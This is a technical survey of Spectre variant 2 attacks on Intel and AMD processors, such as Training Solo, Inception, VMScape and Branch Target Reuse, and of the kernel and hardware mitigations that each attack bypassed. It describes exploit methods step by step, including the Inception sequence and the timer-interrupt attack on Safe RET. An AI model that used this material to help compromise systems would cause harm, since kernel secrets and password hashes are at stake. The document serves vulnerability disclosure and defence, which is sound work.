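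Disabling eBPF stopped the published exploit but left the branch history shared. This was enough only if attackers had no other source of gadgets, and there was already reason to doubt that. Barberis and colleagues had searched the kernel for ordinary functions that an indirect branch could reach and that contained two loads, the second depending on the first. They found 1,177 such functions, as well as 99 suitable branches to attack, each with at least one register under the user's control. They called the functions only "potential" gadgets because they had not checked whether the registers an attacker controls at a given branch are the ones a given gadget needs.

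In 2024 VUSec presented InSpectre Gadget, a tool that makes this check. It uses symbolic execution, following the code with unknowns in place of actual values. For each load it records how the address depends on the initial registers, and so which of them an attacker would have to control. It also looks for dispatch gadgets, which leak nothing themselves but perform another indirect jump to an address that the attacker can set. Labels and tags restrict the attacker's first jump to destinations that the kernel uses, but this second jump can go anywhere, including to a leaking fragment that no indirect branch targets.

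VUSec used one of these, in a function called `unix_poll` that handles local sockets, to build native branch history injection. The attack uses only code already present in the kernel, so it bypasses the eBPF restriction, and no stricter version would have helped. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Resurrect Spectre v2 Attack Against Intel CPUs* reported that it worked against Linux on Intel's latest generation of processors.

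### Clearing the history

Developers then had to deal with the history itself. On older Intel chips, the kernel runs a sequence of harmless branches as soon as it takes over from a program, which pushes the program's branches out of the buffer. From Alder Lake and Sapphire Rapids onward, Intel offers a faster hardware setting, BHI_DIS_S, which is meant to stop user history from selecting the kernel's predictions. Still newer chips report a flag, BHI_NO, if they don't need the setting. Linux also hardened the indirect branch that dispatched system calls, which both exploits had made an obvious target.

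In *Training Solo* (2025), Wiebing and Giuffrida measured what these protections do. With BHI_DIS_S on, most of the processor cores they tested ignored the history while in the kernel and predicted from the branch's address alone. With BHI_NO, the large cores of Intel's Lunar Lake predicted from addresses until the kernel had run 129 branches, and only then began to use history. By that point, the kernel's own branches had filled the 66 places in the history that the predictor uses.

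The protections thus kept user history out of kernel predictions, apparently without exception. Wiebing and Giuffrida assumed perfect isolation, with no implementation faults, and asked what an attacker could still do.

### A victim that trains itself

Isolation assumes that a user program can train the predictor only by running its own code in user mode. But a program can also influence which code the kernel runs, by making system calls. If it can get the kernel to execute both the branches that set up a bad prediction and the branch that follows it, they all carry kernel labels, and the processor can't use the labels to separate them. Researchers had thought this was practical only for attackers who could load programs into the kernel through something like eBPF.

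Wiebing and Giuffrida used classic BPF, the predecessor of eBPF. It allows only simple conditions and forward jumps, so it cannot be used to write a gadget or an indirect branch. Any user can install a classic BPF filter, and browsers and container software do so to limit which system calls a program may make. The kernel compiles every condition into a branch. Their filter examined a system call's arguments bit by bit and jumped wherever a bit was 1. The arguments therefore determined the branch history, and the attackers could try different histories by changing the arguments. The filter runs after the kernel has cleared the user's history, so the clearing does not remove the history that the filter creates.

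In the full exploit, the branch history left by the filter misdirected a branch in another system call's handler, where the attacker controlled seven registers. The processor jumped to `unix_poll`, the dispatch gadget from the native attack, and from there to code that leaked a secret. The exploit worked on Tiger Lake and on Lunar Lake, which was then Intel's latest, at 1.7 kilobytes per second.

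This needs a processor that uses history in the kernel. Where BHI_DIS_S prevents that, predictions depend on addresses alone, and the processor compares only some of the address bits. On Intel's Golden Cove cores, two branches exactly 16 megabytes apart look identical to the predictor, and the Ubuntu kernel the researchers examined has 22 megabytes of code, enough to contain such pairs. On chips that normally use history, an attacker can force address-only prediction by running a user program that pushes the kernel's history-based entries out of the predictor. Wiebing and Giuffrida found that six indirect branches were enough to do this, drawing on Indirector, an earlier project that had mapped the layout of Intel's indirect predictor to aim attacks precisely.

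The difficulty is finding two kernel branches that collide, one worth attacking and the other with a usable gadget at its destination. There were 149 branches worth attacking, each with an average of 39 possible partners, which makes 5,811 pairs. On a Comet Lake chip, the probability that a pair collides is 1 in 2<sup>22</sup>, so a given kernel build has about a 0.14 per cent chance of containing a usable collision. Newer designs compare more bits, which makes collisions rarer. The researchers found no usable pair in their own kernel. They argue that someone attacking thousands of differently built machines would probably find one, which seems right, but their evidence for this part of the case is an estimate rather than an exploit.

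### Direct branches that steer indirect ones

While testing collisions, the pair unexpectedly found that Intel's tenth- and eleventh-generation chips sometimes used the destination of a direct branch to predict that of an indirect one. A direct branch has its destination written into the instruction, but the processor also stores it in the branch target buffer so that it can fetch the next code early. For the wrong prediction to occur, the indirect branch must lie in the lower half of a 64-byte cache line and the direct branch in the upper half of a line whose address looks the same to the predictor. Intel named the flaw Indirect Target Selection.

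The kernel contains far more direct branches than indirect ones, and classic BPF filters consist largely of direct branches. The researchers loaded dummy filters until they could predict where the next one would land in memory, then placed a filter whose branch lined up with the indirect branch they wanted to misdirect. The processor stores short jumps as an offset of 10 or 12 bits, so the misdirected branch can only land nearby. The researchers found a dispatch gadget 138 bytes away. The exploit read memory at up to 17 kilobytes per second and took a minute on average to find the administrator's password hash.

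Indirect Target Selection also broke isolation outright. When an operating system switches between two users' programs, it can execute an indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB), which is supposed to discard old predictions so that one program cannot influence the next. On the affected chips, the barrier left the short offsets of direct branches in place. Intel also found that on some chips a guest virtual machine could misdirect its host despite eIBRS. Wiebing and Giuffrida confirmed this on Comet Lake by leaking data at 8.5 kilobytes per second, though they had added the vulnerable branch and the gadget to the hypervisor themselves. A related flaw in the newer Lion Cove cores allowed attacks across the barrier with fewer restrictions.

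The two findings need different repairs. A barrier that fails to discard predictions is an implementation fault, and Intel corrected it with microcode. The attack through a filter's history succeeds even when every protection works as designed, so Intel advised clearing the history again after each classic BPF filter and after any other kernel code that lets a user shape the history. Intel added an instruction for this purpose, the Indirect Branch History Fence. For Indirect Target Selection inside the kernel, Linux moves indirect branches to the upper halves of cache lines. Vendors recommended nothing further for collisions between the addresses of indirect branches.

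So developers again have to find the dangerous places and put a fence at each. Wiebing and Giuffrida compare this to the situation with variant 1. There are alternatives to fences. On AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5, they found that the processor fetches the code predicted for the kernel's indirect branches but does not speculatively execute it. Intel's newer chips have a setting that disables indirect prediction, but the setting is off by default.

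### When isolation breaks its own rules

*Training Solo* assumed that the isolation was perfect. In the same month, May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Branch Privilege Injection, which showed that on Intel's chips it was not. The predictor records a branch's destination slightly after the branch executes, and in the meantime the program may have entered the kernel. If the attacker times this right, the processor labels the user program's destination as belonging to the kernel. The kernel then follows a destination that the user program chose freely, which eIBRS is meant to prevent.

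This is an implementation fault under any reading of the specification. It gives an attacker more freedom than branch history injection, which could only pick among the kernel's own destinations. But it is weaker evidence against isolation, because Intel could correct the order of events with microcode, and a chip that labelled its entries correctly would not have had the problem. The same is true of a flaw described in grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024), where a bug in Intel's microcode let some return predictions survive the barrier. Timing also matters in Interrupt Injection, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in August. A program times a hardware interrupt to arrive after the predictor is cleaned but before it is next used.

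### The program beside the hypervisor

Cloud providers depend on the boundary between a guest virtual machine and its host. Most work on that boundary had focused on the host's kernel, but much of a typical hypervisor runs as an ordinary user program. Under Linux this program is usually QEMU, which emulates disks, network cards and other devices for the guest and may hold the keys to the guest's encrypted disk.

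VMScape, published by another ETH Zurich team in September 2025, attacks QEMU. On AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's Coffee Lake, a guest can control indirect branch predictions in the host's user programs. According to the abstract reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs* (2025), a guest on a Zen 4 machine read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes per second, and the exposed memory included disk encryption keys. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so even this slow rate is enough to leak one.

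AMD's protection for kernel branches, which had worked so well in *Training Solo*, did not apply, because QEMU is not part of the kernel. The barrier between programs did not help either, because operating systems use it when they switch from one program to another, and they treat a guest and its QEMU process as the same program. VMScape therefore bypasses both defenses. The researchers propose flushing the predictor selectively, which they found adds very little overhead in common situations.

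### Predictions that outlive the code

VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), published at the end of September, returned to self-training with a different method. Browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel contain just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs, delete it when it is no longer needed, and reuse the memory. The processor ensures that it eventually executes the new code, but it may keep its predictions about the old code.

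An attacker installs a classic BPF filter and has the kernel run it, so that the branch predictor records where the filter starts. The attacker then replaces it with another filter that overlaps the same memory. The next time the kernel jumps to a filter, the processor may follow the old prediction and land in the middle of the new one. Because machine instructions vary in length, the same bytes mean something different if the processor starts reading them one or two bytes later. VUSec used this to hide a gadget in the second filter's numerical constants, which the kernel's checks treated as harmless numbers. Linux has an optional protection that scrambles such constants, but VUSec defeated it too by hiding the instructions in the lengths of jumps.

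The exploit reads 8 bytes per second, though TechRadar gives more than 5 kilobytes per second without explaining the difference. VUSec needed to read only a little data because it followed the kernel's pointers from one running process to the next until it reached the one that held the administrator's password hash. This took an average of three minutes on one Intel core design and five on another, according to IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux*.

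The results on other compilers are less complete. In Firefox, VUSec showed that old predictions survive the replacement of code, but did not build a working browser exploit. Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, masks every memory access by untrusted code, much as V8 did against variant 1. A stale prediction can make the processor skip the mask and go straight to the access, so variant 2 can defeat a sound fix for variant 1. In the experiments, however, GraalVM's own activity overwrote the predictions before VUSec could use them.

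Hardware makers replied that processors already have the barrier and that software should use it. Linux now does. Linux's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026) describes a flush of the indirect predictors before the kernel writes a new filter into used memory, and a companion patch makes the flush an IBPB on x86 processors. The patch skips the flush where the kernel reaches its filters through a retpoline, since that doesn't use predictions from the branch target buffer. The repair should protect classic BPF whatever gadget an attacker hides in the filter, but it doesn't protect other compilers. Oracle chose to randomise where GraalVM reuses memory, which makes the attack harder without removing the stale predictions. Mozilla is relying on site isolation, which is not yet fully deployed in Firefox.

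Disabling unprivileged eBPF did not help here, as Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* points out. Linux can hardly disable classic BPF too, because Docker and Chrome depend on it.

| Fix | What it assumed | Attack that disproved it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| eIBRS and CSV2 | Separating stored destinations is enough, even with a shared history | Branch history injection (2022) | Bypass |
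| Disabling unprivileged eBPF | Attackers have to supply their own gadget | Native branch history injection (2024) | Sidestep |
| History clearing and BHI_NO | Only history from user programs is dangerous | *Training Solo*, history from filters (2025) | Bypass |
| IBPB | The barrier discards every prediction that can steer an indirect branch | Indirect Target Selection and the Lion Cove flaw (2025) | Implementation fault |
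| eIBRS | The processor labels each destination with the mode that produced it | Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | Implementation fault |
| Isolation of host from guest | The host's kernel is the part that needs protection from a guest | VMScape (2025) | Sidestep |
| Isolation of kernel from user | Predictions that the kernel made for itself are safe to follow | Branch Target Reuse (2026) | Bypass |

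## Inception and AMD's successive protections for return instructions

Retpoline protects an indirect jump by turning it into a return, so a kernel that uses retpoline depends on how the processor predicts returns. Researchers have attacked those predictions since 2018. On AMD processors, Linux has protected returns first with jmp2ret and then with Safe RET. Attackers bypassed both by tampering with the predictor after the kernel had cleaned it.

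### How processors predict returns

A call saves its return address both on the program's stack and in the return stack buffer, which the processor uses to predict where the matching return will go. Each call adds an address to the top of the buffer, and each return takes the top address as its prediction. The buffer holds 32 addresses on AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs.

These predictions are correct as long as the buffer matches the stack. Two attacks published in 2018, *ret2spec* and SpectreRSB, created mismatches. In the simplest case, the attacker's program makes calls that leave addresses in the buffer, and the operating system then switches to another program. If that program executes a return whose address is missing from the buffer, the processor uses one of the attacker's addresses and transiently continues there. *ret2spec* describes how a local attacker can use return predictions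 to speculatively run code of their choice in another process.

Operating systems responded by "stuffing" the return stack buffer with harmless addresses at each context switch. This overwrites any addresses an attacker left there, so a return with no address of its own leads to code that leaks nothing. Stuffing doesn't help if the processor predicts a return from some other structure, as in Retbleed, or if an attacker can add new addresses after the switch, as in Inception.

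### Retbleed: predicting a return as a jump

*RETBLEED* (Wikner and Razavi, 2022) showed that Intel and AMD processors sometimes predict returns the way they predict indirect jumps. An attacker can then steer the prediction through the branch target buffer, which retpoline was supposed to prevent.

On Intel's processors, this happens when the return stack buffer runs empty. If the kernel makes more nested calls than the buffer can hold, the buffer loses the oldest addresses. When the kernel reaches the matching returns, the processor falls back on its other predictors. Gupta notes in *x86/speculation*, a Linux kernel change, that branch history can influence this fallback.

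AMD's processors look up an address in the branch target buffer before determining what kind of instruction it holds. If an attacker has trained an indirect jump at an address that the predictor can't distinguish from the return's, the processor treats the kernel's return as that jump. The attack therefore doesn't require an empty return stack buffer, and a return can be vulnerable no matter how few calls come before it.

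To train the predictor, the attacker's program jumps to the address of a disclosure gadget in the kernel. The program has no permission to run code there, so the processor raises a page fault, from which the program recovers. By then the predictor has stored the destination. Wikner and Razavi leaked kernel memory at 219 bytes per second on Intel's Coffee Lake and 3.9 kilobytes per second on AMD's Zen 2. All About Circuits reports that they found 1,069 vulnerable returns across 96 system calls.

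Retbleed can attack ordinary returns, which retpoline never covered, or bypass retpoline itself by attacking the return inside it. The bypass was awkward for AMD, which had switched from its LFENCE-based version of retpoline to the generic one earlier in 2022.

On vulnerable Intel chips, Linux developers turned on IBRS, the slow hardware control they had avoided in 2018. The researchers' website, *Retbleed*, gives an overhead of 14 per cent for the AMD fix and 39 per cent for the Intel one, while SecurityWeek reported up to 28 per cent. Linux developers then worked on a faster alternative for Intel, which tracks how deeply the kernel's calls are nested and refills the return stack buffer when it runs out. *Stuffing the return stack buffer* (2022), an article on the Linux news site LWN, considered this better than IBRS but cautioned that nobody had proved it would withstand future research.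 Some Intel chips also let the kernel switch off the fallback to other predictors.

### One shared return

Call tracking could not protect AMD's processors, because they could predict a return as a jump even when the buffer was full. To prevent this, the kernel would have had to clean the predictor's entry for each of its returns.

AMD's jmp2ret replaces each return in the kernel with a direct jump to one shared return, so that only one return's branch predictor entry has to be cleared. Whenever the kernel takes over from a program, it makes the processor treat the address of the shared return as an ordinary instruction, which removes any jump prediction an attacker has planted there. The processor then predicts the return from the return stack buffer, as it should.

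This fixes the confusion between returns and jumps for the whole kernel. But the kernel cleans the predictor entry only when control passes into the kernel, so the protection fails if an attacker can poison the predictor again before the kernel reaches the shared return.

### Predicting a branch where there is none

In AMD's early lookup, the branch target buffer predicts whether an address holds a branch at all, as well as the branch's type and destination. An attacker can therefore make the processor predict a jump at an instruction that does simple arithmetic. Wikner, Trujillo and Razavi named this effect Phantom.

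The processor detects the falsely predicted branch as soon as it decodes the instruction, which usually leaves too little time to leak memory. Zen 1 and Zen 2 can execute a little code at the predicted destination, while Zen 3 and Zen 4 only fetch and decode it. AMD at first said that the two newer designs were immune. For Zen 2, it revealed an undocumented setting that should stop the processor from executing code after a false branch, and Linux turned the setting on by default.

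Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi (2023), in *INCEPTION*, used this brief mistake to train the predictor instead of leaking data directly. They found that when an AMD processor predicts a call, it adds a return address to the return stack buffer before checking that the call exists. No instruction has to execute, so the attack also works on Zen 3 and Zen 4. It bypasses both the Zen 2 setting and Automatic IBRS, AMD's version of the hardware isolation that Intel calls eIBRS.

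Suppose the kernel contains a disclosure gadget, and let P be an address just before it. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker's program trains the predictor to expect a jump to P at an ordinary kernel instruction that runs shortly before a return.
2. It also trains the predictor to expect a call at P whose destination is P itself.
3. The program makes a system call. When the kernel reaches the ordinary instruction, the processor follows the false jump to P.
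4. At P, the processor predicts a call, adds the gadget's address to the return stack buffer, and goes to P again. It repeats this until it decodes the ordinary instruction and discovers the mistake.
5. The processor discards the false jump and calls, but the gadget's address remains in the buffer. The kernel's next return uses it, and the processor transiently runs the gadget.

The return in step 5 gives the attacker much more time than the false jump did, because the processor has to read the real return address from memory before it can detect that its prediction was wrong.

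With jmp2ret active, the processor recognises the shared return as a return and uses the return stack buffer. But the attacker has filled that buffer since the kernel cleaned it, so Inception bypasses both jmp2ret and buffer stuffing on kernel entry.

### Filling the buffer

AMD's processors try to recover from calls that they later discard, so one false address is not enough. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the buffer has 31 usable entries, and Trujillo and colleagues had to overwrite all of them before the processor would use the false ones. The loop in step 4 overwrote only 18. When both hardware threads of a core are busy, though, these processors give each thread 15 entries. The attackers therefore ran other work on the second thread, so that 18 false calls were enough to overwrite every entry.

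Zen 3 and Zen 4 don't divide the buffer this way, but the loop still gets past their recovery mechanism, overwriting only part of the buffer. On Zen 4, the attackers controlled the next 16 predictions after the kernel had used up eight uncorrupted entries. On Zen 3, they controlled a single return after 17 uncorrupted ones.

They tested the complete exploit with all of Linux's default mitigations on:

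| Processor | Leak rate | Accuracy | Runs that found the administrator's password hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 2 | 126 bytes per second | 89.9 per cent | 10 of 10, median 11 minutes 38 seconds |
| Zen 4 | 39 bytes per second | 93.5 per cent | 6 of 10, median 40 minutes |

The team found no single gadget suitable for one step of the attack on Zen 4, so they filled the buffer with two different addresses. The return at the end of the first gadget then led to the second, much as *SpecROP* chains gadgets together. On Zen 3, they could redirect returns but found no usable gadget in the kernel they examined. They suggest that other kernel versions may contain one, so the lack of an exploit is weak evidence that Zen 3 is safe.

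None of the Intel processors that Trujillo and colleagues tested let discarded calls poison the return stack buffer. Intel patents describe a separate buffer for speculative calls, which would explain the result. On most of these chips, though, discarded jumps could still train the branch target buffer. The researchers regard training by discarded instructions as the root cause. They propose that processors update their predictors only when an instruction becomes final, or keep speculative updates in a separate copy that they can throw away. Either change would require new hardware or an undocumented setting.

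### Safe RET

For existing processors, Linux adopted Safe RET. It keeps the single shared return but puts a fresh, harmless address in the buffer immediately before using it. In simplified form, the code is:

```
1  return_thunk:
2      call safe_ret
3      (trap)
4  safe_ret:
5      (remove the newest address from the stack in memory)
6      ret
```

A return now takes four steps:

1. The kernel jumps to line 1 instead of executing a return. At this point, the return stack buffer may hold anything.
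2. The call on line 2 saves the address of line 3 in two places, on the stack in memory and at the top of the return stack buffer.
3. Line 5 removes the copy in memory, so the stack again ends with the address to which the function should return. The copy in the buffer stays.
4. The return on line 6 takes its prediction from the buffer and transiently goes to the trap on line 3. Once the processor has read the correct address from the stack, it discards that work and continues in the right place.

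Like retpoline, Safe RET deliberately makes the processor mispredict. The Linux kernel documentation's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)*, which uses AMD's name for the flaw, suggests counting mispredictions to check that the protection works. In its example, a kernel with Safe RET executed 137,167 returns in ten seconds, and the processor mispredicted practically all of them. With the protection off, it mispredicted 4,074 of 201,627 returns, or about 2 per cent.

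Safe RET also has to protect its own instructions. If an attacker planted a false call on line 5 or 6, the processor would add another address on top of the harmless one. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the kernel therefore runs the same bytes from a different starting point whenever it takes over from a program. The bytes of lines 5 and 6 are then part of a long number inside another instruction, so the predictor records that they contain no branch. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, the kernel gets the same effect by running code at a different address that the predictor treats as the same as Safe RET's.

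With jmp2ret, an attacker could poison the buffer at any time between the kernel's entry and the return. Safe RET reduces that period to the two instructions on lines 5 and 6. Newer AMD processors can report that they don't need Safe RET at the boundary between programs and the kernel, but the boundary between a guest virtual machine and its host still needs a separate setting.

### The barrier as an alternative

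The kernel can also execute the predictor barrier, IBPB, every time it takes over from a program. This seems more thorough than protecting one instruction, because the barrier is supposed to discard all old predictions. Trujillo and colleagues measured overheads of 93.1 to 239.2 per cent on Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2, depending on the design. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, they found the existing barrier insufficient against Inception. AMD extended the barrier to also discard predictions about what kind of branch an address holds.

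In 2024, grsecurity reported that the barrier was still incomplete. Besides exploiting the Intel microcode bug, the researchers read privileged memory on certain AMD processors, even though the systems executed the barrier on every entry to the kernel. Systems whose administrators had accepted the larger slowdown for better protection could therefore still be vulnerable.

grsecurity attributes the AMD leak to a "semantics issue" rather than to buggy microcode. That suggests the kernel relied on the barrier for something that AMD had not defined it to do. Either way, both leaks are implementation faults by the standard used so far, since a barrier that discarded every relevant prediction would have stopped them. They are still a problem for anyone who treats the barrier as a reliable last resort, because software can't inspect the predictor to see whether anything survived.

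### An interrupt between cleaning and use

Safe RET's remaining two instructions take up six bytes on Zen 2 and normally run within tens of nanoseconds. In *TONTOU* (2026), Trujillo and Yan poisoned the buffer in that time with a technique they call Interrupt Injection.

An interrupt from a timer, keyboard or network card makes the processor pause the code it is running, execute a handler, and then resume. Any Linux program can set a timer with nanosecond resolution, so an attacker can try to make one expire just after Safe RET has put its harmless address in the buffer.

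A timer interrupt alone is usually of little use to the attacker. The handler's calls leave new addresses in the buffer, because under Safe RET each return uses up the harmless address just added and never reaches the older ones. But these are the places where the handler's functions return, which are unlikely to be useful gadgets. Trujillo and Yan therefore combined the interrupt with Inception, planting the false jump on an instruction near the very end of the handler. The processor then filled the buffer with the gadget's address right before it resumed Safe RET, and the return on line 6 went to the gadget instead of the trap.

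To hit the six bytes, the attackers used a repeating timer and waited for each interrupt before starting the next attempt, which kept their program in step with the timer. With this method, up to 97 per cent of interrupts on Zen 2 arrived during a test system call. To widen the window within the call, a program on the core's other thread kept pushing Safe RET's instructions out of the first- and second-level caches, so that the processor had to fetch them from further away.

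The attackers also needed a system call during which they controlled the registers the gadget would use. They chose `write`, which left two registers under their control. Between 5 and 12 per cent of interrupts landed inside Safe RET, and about 2 per cent did so while they controlled both registers.

On a Zen 2 machine running Linux 6.14 with default protections, the exploit first located the kernel in memory, succeeding in all ten runs in a median of about nine minutes. It then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97 per cent accuracy. In a separate test of ten runs, averaging 18 minutes each, it found the file with the password hashes five times. Before Safe RET existed, Inception had read memory at 126 bytes per second on another Zen 2 chip. Safe RET seems to have made the attack about 23 times slower, though the machines and kernels differed.

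### Results on other processors

The same test produced no mispredictions on Zen 4. Inception doesn't overwrite the newest entries in that processor's buffer, and the return in Safe RET uses the newest one. When Trujillo and Yan added returns to use up those entries, mispredictions appeared. Researchers at Google had shown in 2024 that Inception can poison the whole buffer on Zen 3 and Zen 4 if the false jump follows an instruction that makes the processor finish all earlier work. An attacker who found such an instruction in the interrupt handler might therefore succeed, but nobody has demonstrated this.

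On Intel's processors, Trujillo and Yan attacked indirect jumps instead of returns. The kernel clears or isolates the branch history on entry, but an interrupt handler then executes its own branches, which create new history. If the same handler runs shortly before two different jumps, it can leave them with matching histories, and the processor may then predict that the second jump will go to the first one's destination. The attacker doesn't have to control what the handler does, as long as it does the same thing both times.

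| Processor | Protection tested | Attempts that caused the intended misprediction |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 0.75 per cent |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | None |
| Intel Arrow Lake | BHI_DIS_S, hardware isolation of the history | 0.22 per cent |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software clearing of the history | 0.037 per cent |

In these tests, the researchers added the victim code and the gadget to the kernel themselves. For the Intel tests, they also enlarged the window by having the kernel copy 8,192 bytes between the cleaning and the jump. The Intel results therefore show that an interrupt can undo the protection, but they don't show a leak from an ordinary kernel. An attacker would also need a reachable gadget and control of the right registers for that. Trujillo and Yan note that native branch history injection and *Training Solo* had both, and they believe a complete attack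 on Intel is possible.

The Arrow Lake result was a surprise because earlier measurements had found that BHI_DIS_S stops the kernel's predictions from using history. On Raptor Lake, an older design with the same setting, the researchers saw no mispredictions. They suspect that Arrow Lake uses the newer BHI_NO design, which *Training Solo* had found to use history again after enough kernel branches. If so, kernel developers can't rely on a setting's name to know exactly what it does on a given chip.

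### A shared assumption and three replies

Trujillo and Yan argue that many defences against variant 2 have the same weakness. Each cleans or isolates part of the predictor some time before the processor uses it, and relies on an attacker being unable to influence the predictor in between. The researchers call attacks on this interval TONTOU, for "time of neutralisation to time of use". The name follows an older one for software bugs in which a program checks something, such as a file's permissions, and an attacker changes it before the program uses it.

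Inception fits this description because it poisons the buffer after jmp2ret has finished cleaning. The attacks in *Training Solo* that use a packet filter to create new history fit it too. Interrupts extend the idea to much shorter intervals. Trujillo and Yan think retpoline and buffer stuffing could also be vulnerable if an interrupt handler makes so many calls that it overwrites entries the kernel still needs. They didn't test this, and the attacker wouldn't control the addresses the handler left behind.

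The evidence for the general claim is uneven. *Training Solo* and Inception produced working exploits, so the assumption has failed more than once. For interrupts, the evidence is one complete exploit on an older AMD design and a set of mispredictions on Intel under favourable conditions. The manufacturers' replies differ accordingly.

AMD prepared a kernel patch. Its *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, but says the problem "appears to be associated with the Linux implementation" of Safe RET. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) relates the behaviour to known branch history attacks and says that Intel's existing guidance is sufficient and that the company has seen no complete attack on its processors in practice. The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in that guidance. Arm told the outlet that some of its processors may behave similarly, but that an attacker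 would have no direct control over the predicted destination. It also said its existing guidance already addresses the risk.

Intel and Arm are right that an attacker needs more than a misprediction. But Intel advises clearing or isolating the history on entry to the kernel, and the protections that failed in the experiment already did this, so following the advice as Linux does by default would not prevent the mispredictions.

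### Repairing Safe RET

When an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the Linux patch by Borislav Petkov and David Kaplan of AMD changes the saved registers as if the sequence had already finished. The processor then resumes at the function's real return address without executing line 6. No return uses the poisoned buffer at that point, so the patch works however the attacker poisoned it, not just against the published combination with Inception.

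It also gives AMD's view some support. A small correction closed the gap and kept the idea behind Safe RET, as one would expect with an implementation fault. But the published sequence ran exactly as its designers had intended, and they had not considered interrupts. By that test, Interrupt Injection bypassed the original Safe RET.

The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 6.6.150* (2026), dated 7 August, records the replacement of an incorrect version of the patch in the older 6.6 line. AMD had published its bulletin the day before without naming the patch or a kernel version that contained it, so administrators had little information to help them find the fix. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026) lists a vulnerability number for the flaw, dated 7 August, which makes the fix easier to track.

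Intel's processors would need a different fix, because the kernel can run for a long time before it reaches a vulnerable jump, and blocking interrupts throughout would make the system unresponsive. Trujillo and Yan explain that clearing the history again after each interrupt could even help the attacker, because the attack depends on two jumps having the same history, and clearing would make their histories match. They suggest that, on newer Intel chips, the kernel execute the Indirect Branch History Fence instruction just before returning from an interrupt. Judging by Intel's description of the instruction, this should work, but Intel has not added this step to its guidance.

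## Defences aimed at the whole class, and why few are deployed

Retpoline, hardware isolation of the branch predictor and Safe RET are all meant to control where a processor goes when it mispredicts a branch. Attackers kept finding other ways to steer the prediction, so *INCEPTION*'s lead author, Daniël Trujillo, worked with a colleague at MIT and two engineers at AMD to look for something else that every variant 2 attack needs.

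### Five requirements

*Defeating Transient Execution Attacks by Limiting Secret Reachability* (Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for an attack on an indirect branch. If a defence removes any one of them, the attack fails.

| Requirement | Defences that try to remove it |
|---|---|
| The victim's memory contains a disclosure gadget | Mapping only part of the kernel; disabling unprivileged eBPF |
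| The attacker can make the processor jump to the gadget | Retpoline, return stack stuffing, eIBRS, IBPB, jmp2ret, Safe RET |
| The victim's memory contains a secret | Removing secrets from the kernel's page tables; running websites in separate processes |
| The gadget can get hold of that secret | Register Hiding and ShadowCFI |
| The gadget can pass the secret to the attacker | Hardware proposals such as InvisiSpec and speculative taint tracking |

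Most deployed mitigations are in the second row. They depend on how a particular predictor works, so an attack through another predictor, or through an unknown feature of the same one, can get past them.

Earlier defences treated the third and fourth requirements as one, on the assumption that a gadget can read any secret in the victim's memory. But a gadget needs either the secret itself or its address, and in every earlier attack that the team reviewed, it got one of these from a register. Sometimes the register held the secret, such as a key that the victim was using for encryption. More often it held an address, usually chosen by the attacker, and the gadget read the secret from there.

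### Emptying the registers before each branch

Register Hiding takes the registers away from the gadget. A modified compiler adds instructions around every indirect jump, indirect call and return in the kernel, which work like this:

1. The kernel copies its general-purpose registers into the SSE registers, a separate set for vector arithmetic that the Linux kernel hardly uses.
2. It sets the originals to zero. An interrupt may need a stack at any moment, so instead of clearing the stack pointer, the kernel points it at an empty area of memory.
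3. It executes the branch. If the processor mispredicts and runs a gadget, the gadget finds neither a secret nor a useful address in the registers.
4. At the correct destination, further instructions copy the saved values back.

An attacker could still get around this by choosing a destination that is legitimate for some other branch, because that destination also has the restoring instructions, which would refill the registers for whatever gadget follows.

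ShadowCFI closes this gap. Before the branch, the kernel also saves the real destination in an SSE register. The restoring code at each legitimate destination contains its own address as a constant, for example 0x810777. This code compares the two addresses arithmetically to produce a mask, which is all ones if they match and all zeros if they don't, and applies it to every restored register. At a wrong destination, this sets the registers back to zero. As with index masking against variant 1, the processor can't predict the mask and has to wait for the real address to compute it.

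The attacker may also start transient execution in the middle of an instruction, and the remaining bytes could happen to form an instruction that reads the SSE registers. The team scanned the kernel byte by byte and found 20 accidental reads and 785 accidental writes. Their scanner cleared all the writes and one read, and they judged the other 19 reads harmless after inspecting them by hand. They then ran Inception on a Zen 4 machine against victim code they had added to the kernel. The attack recovered a secret byte from an unprotected kernel but not from the protected one.

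### Faster on AMD, slower on Intel

The team compared its kernel with a standard one on the same Zen 4 machine. Both figures in each row are slowdowns relative to a kernel with all mitigations switched off.

| Test | Linux's default mitigations | Register Hiding and ShadowCFI |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench (individual kernel operations) | 114.1 per cent | 75.9 per cent |
| Average of four server programs | 33.4 per cent | 25.8 per cent |

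On LEBench, the new kernel executed twice as many instructions as the standard one but finished sooner. The standard kernel had almost ten times as many mispredictions because of Safe RET.

The speed gained therefore depends on how much the replaced fixes slowed the machine. On an Intel machine, which doesn't use Safe RET, the team added ShadowCFI to the default protections instead of replacing them. This slowed LEBench by a further 13.5 per cent and the server programs by 8.9 per cent.

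Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would not stop a gadget that works out a secret's address without using the registers. They know of no such attack and think a real program is unlikely to contain such a gadget. Kernel code that keeps values in SSE registers across a branch, as some cryptographic code does, may need changes by hand. The scan covered a kernel without loadable modules. The conference reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, found its security analysis informal and imprecise and said the defence would benefit from a formal proof.

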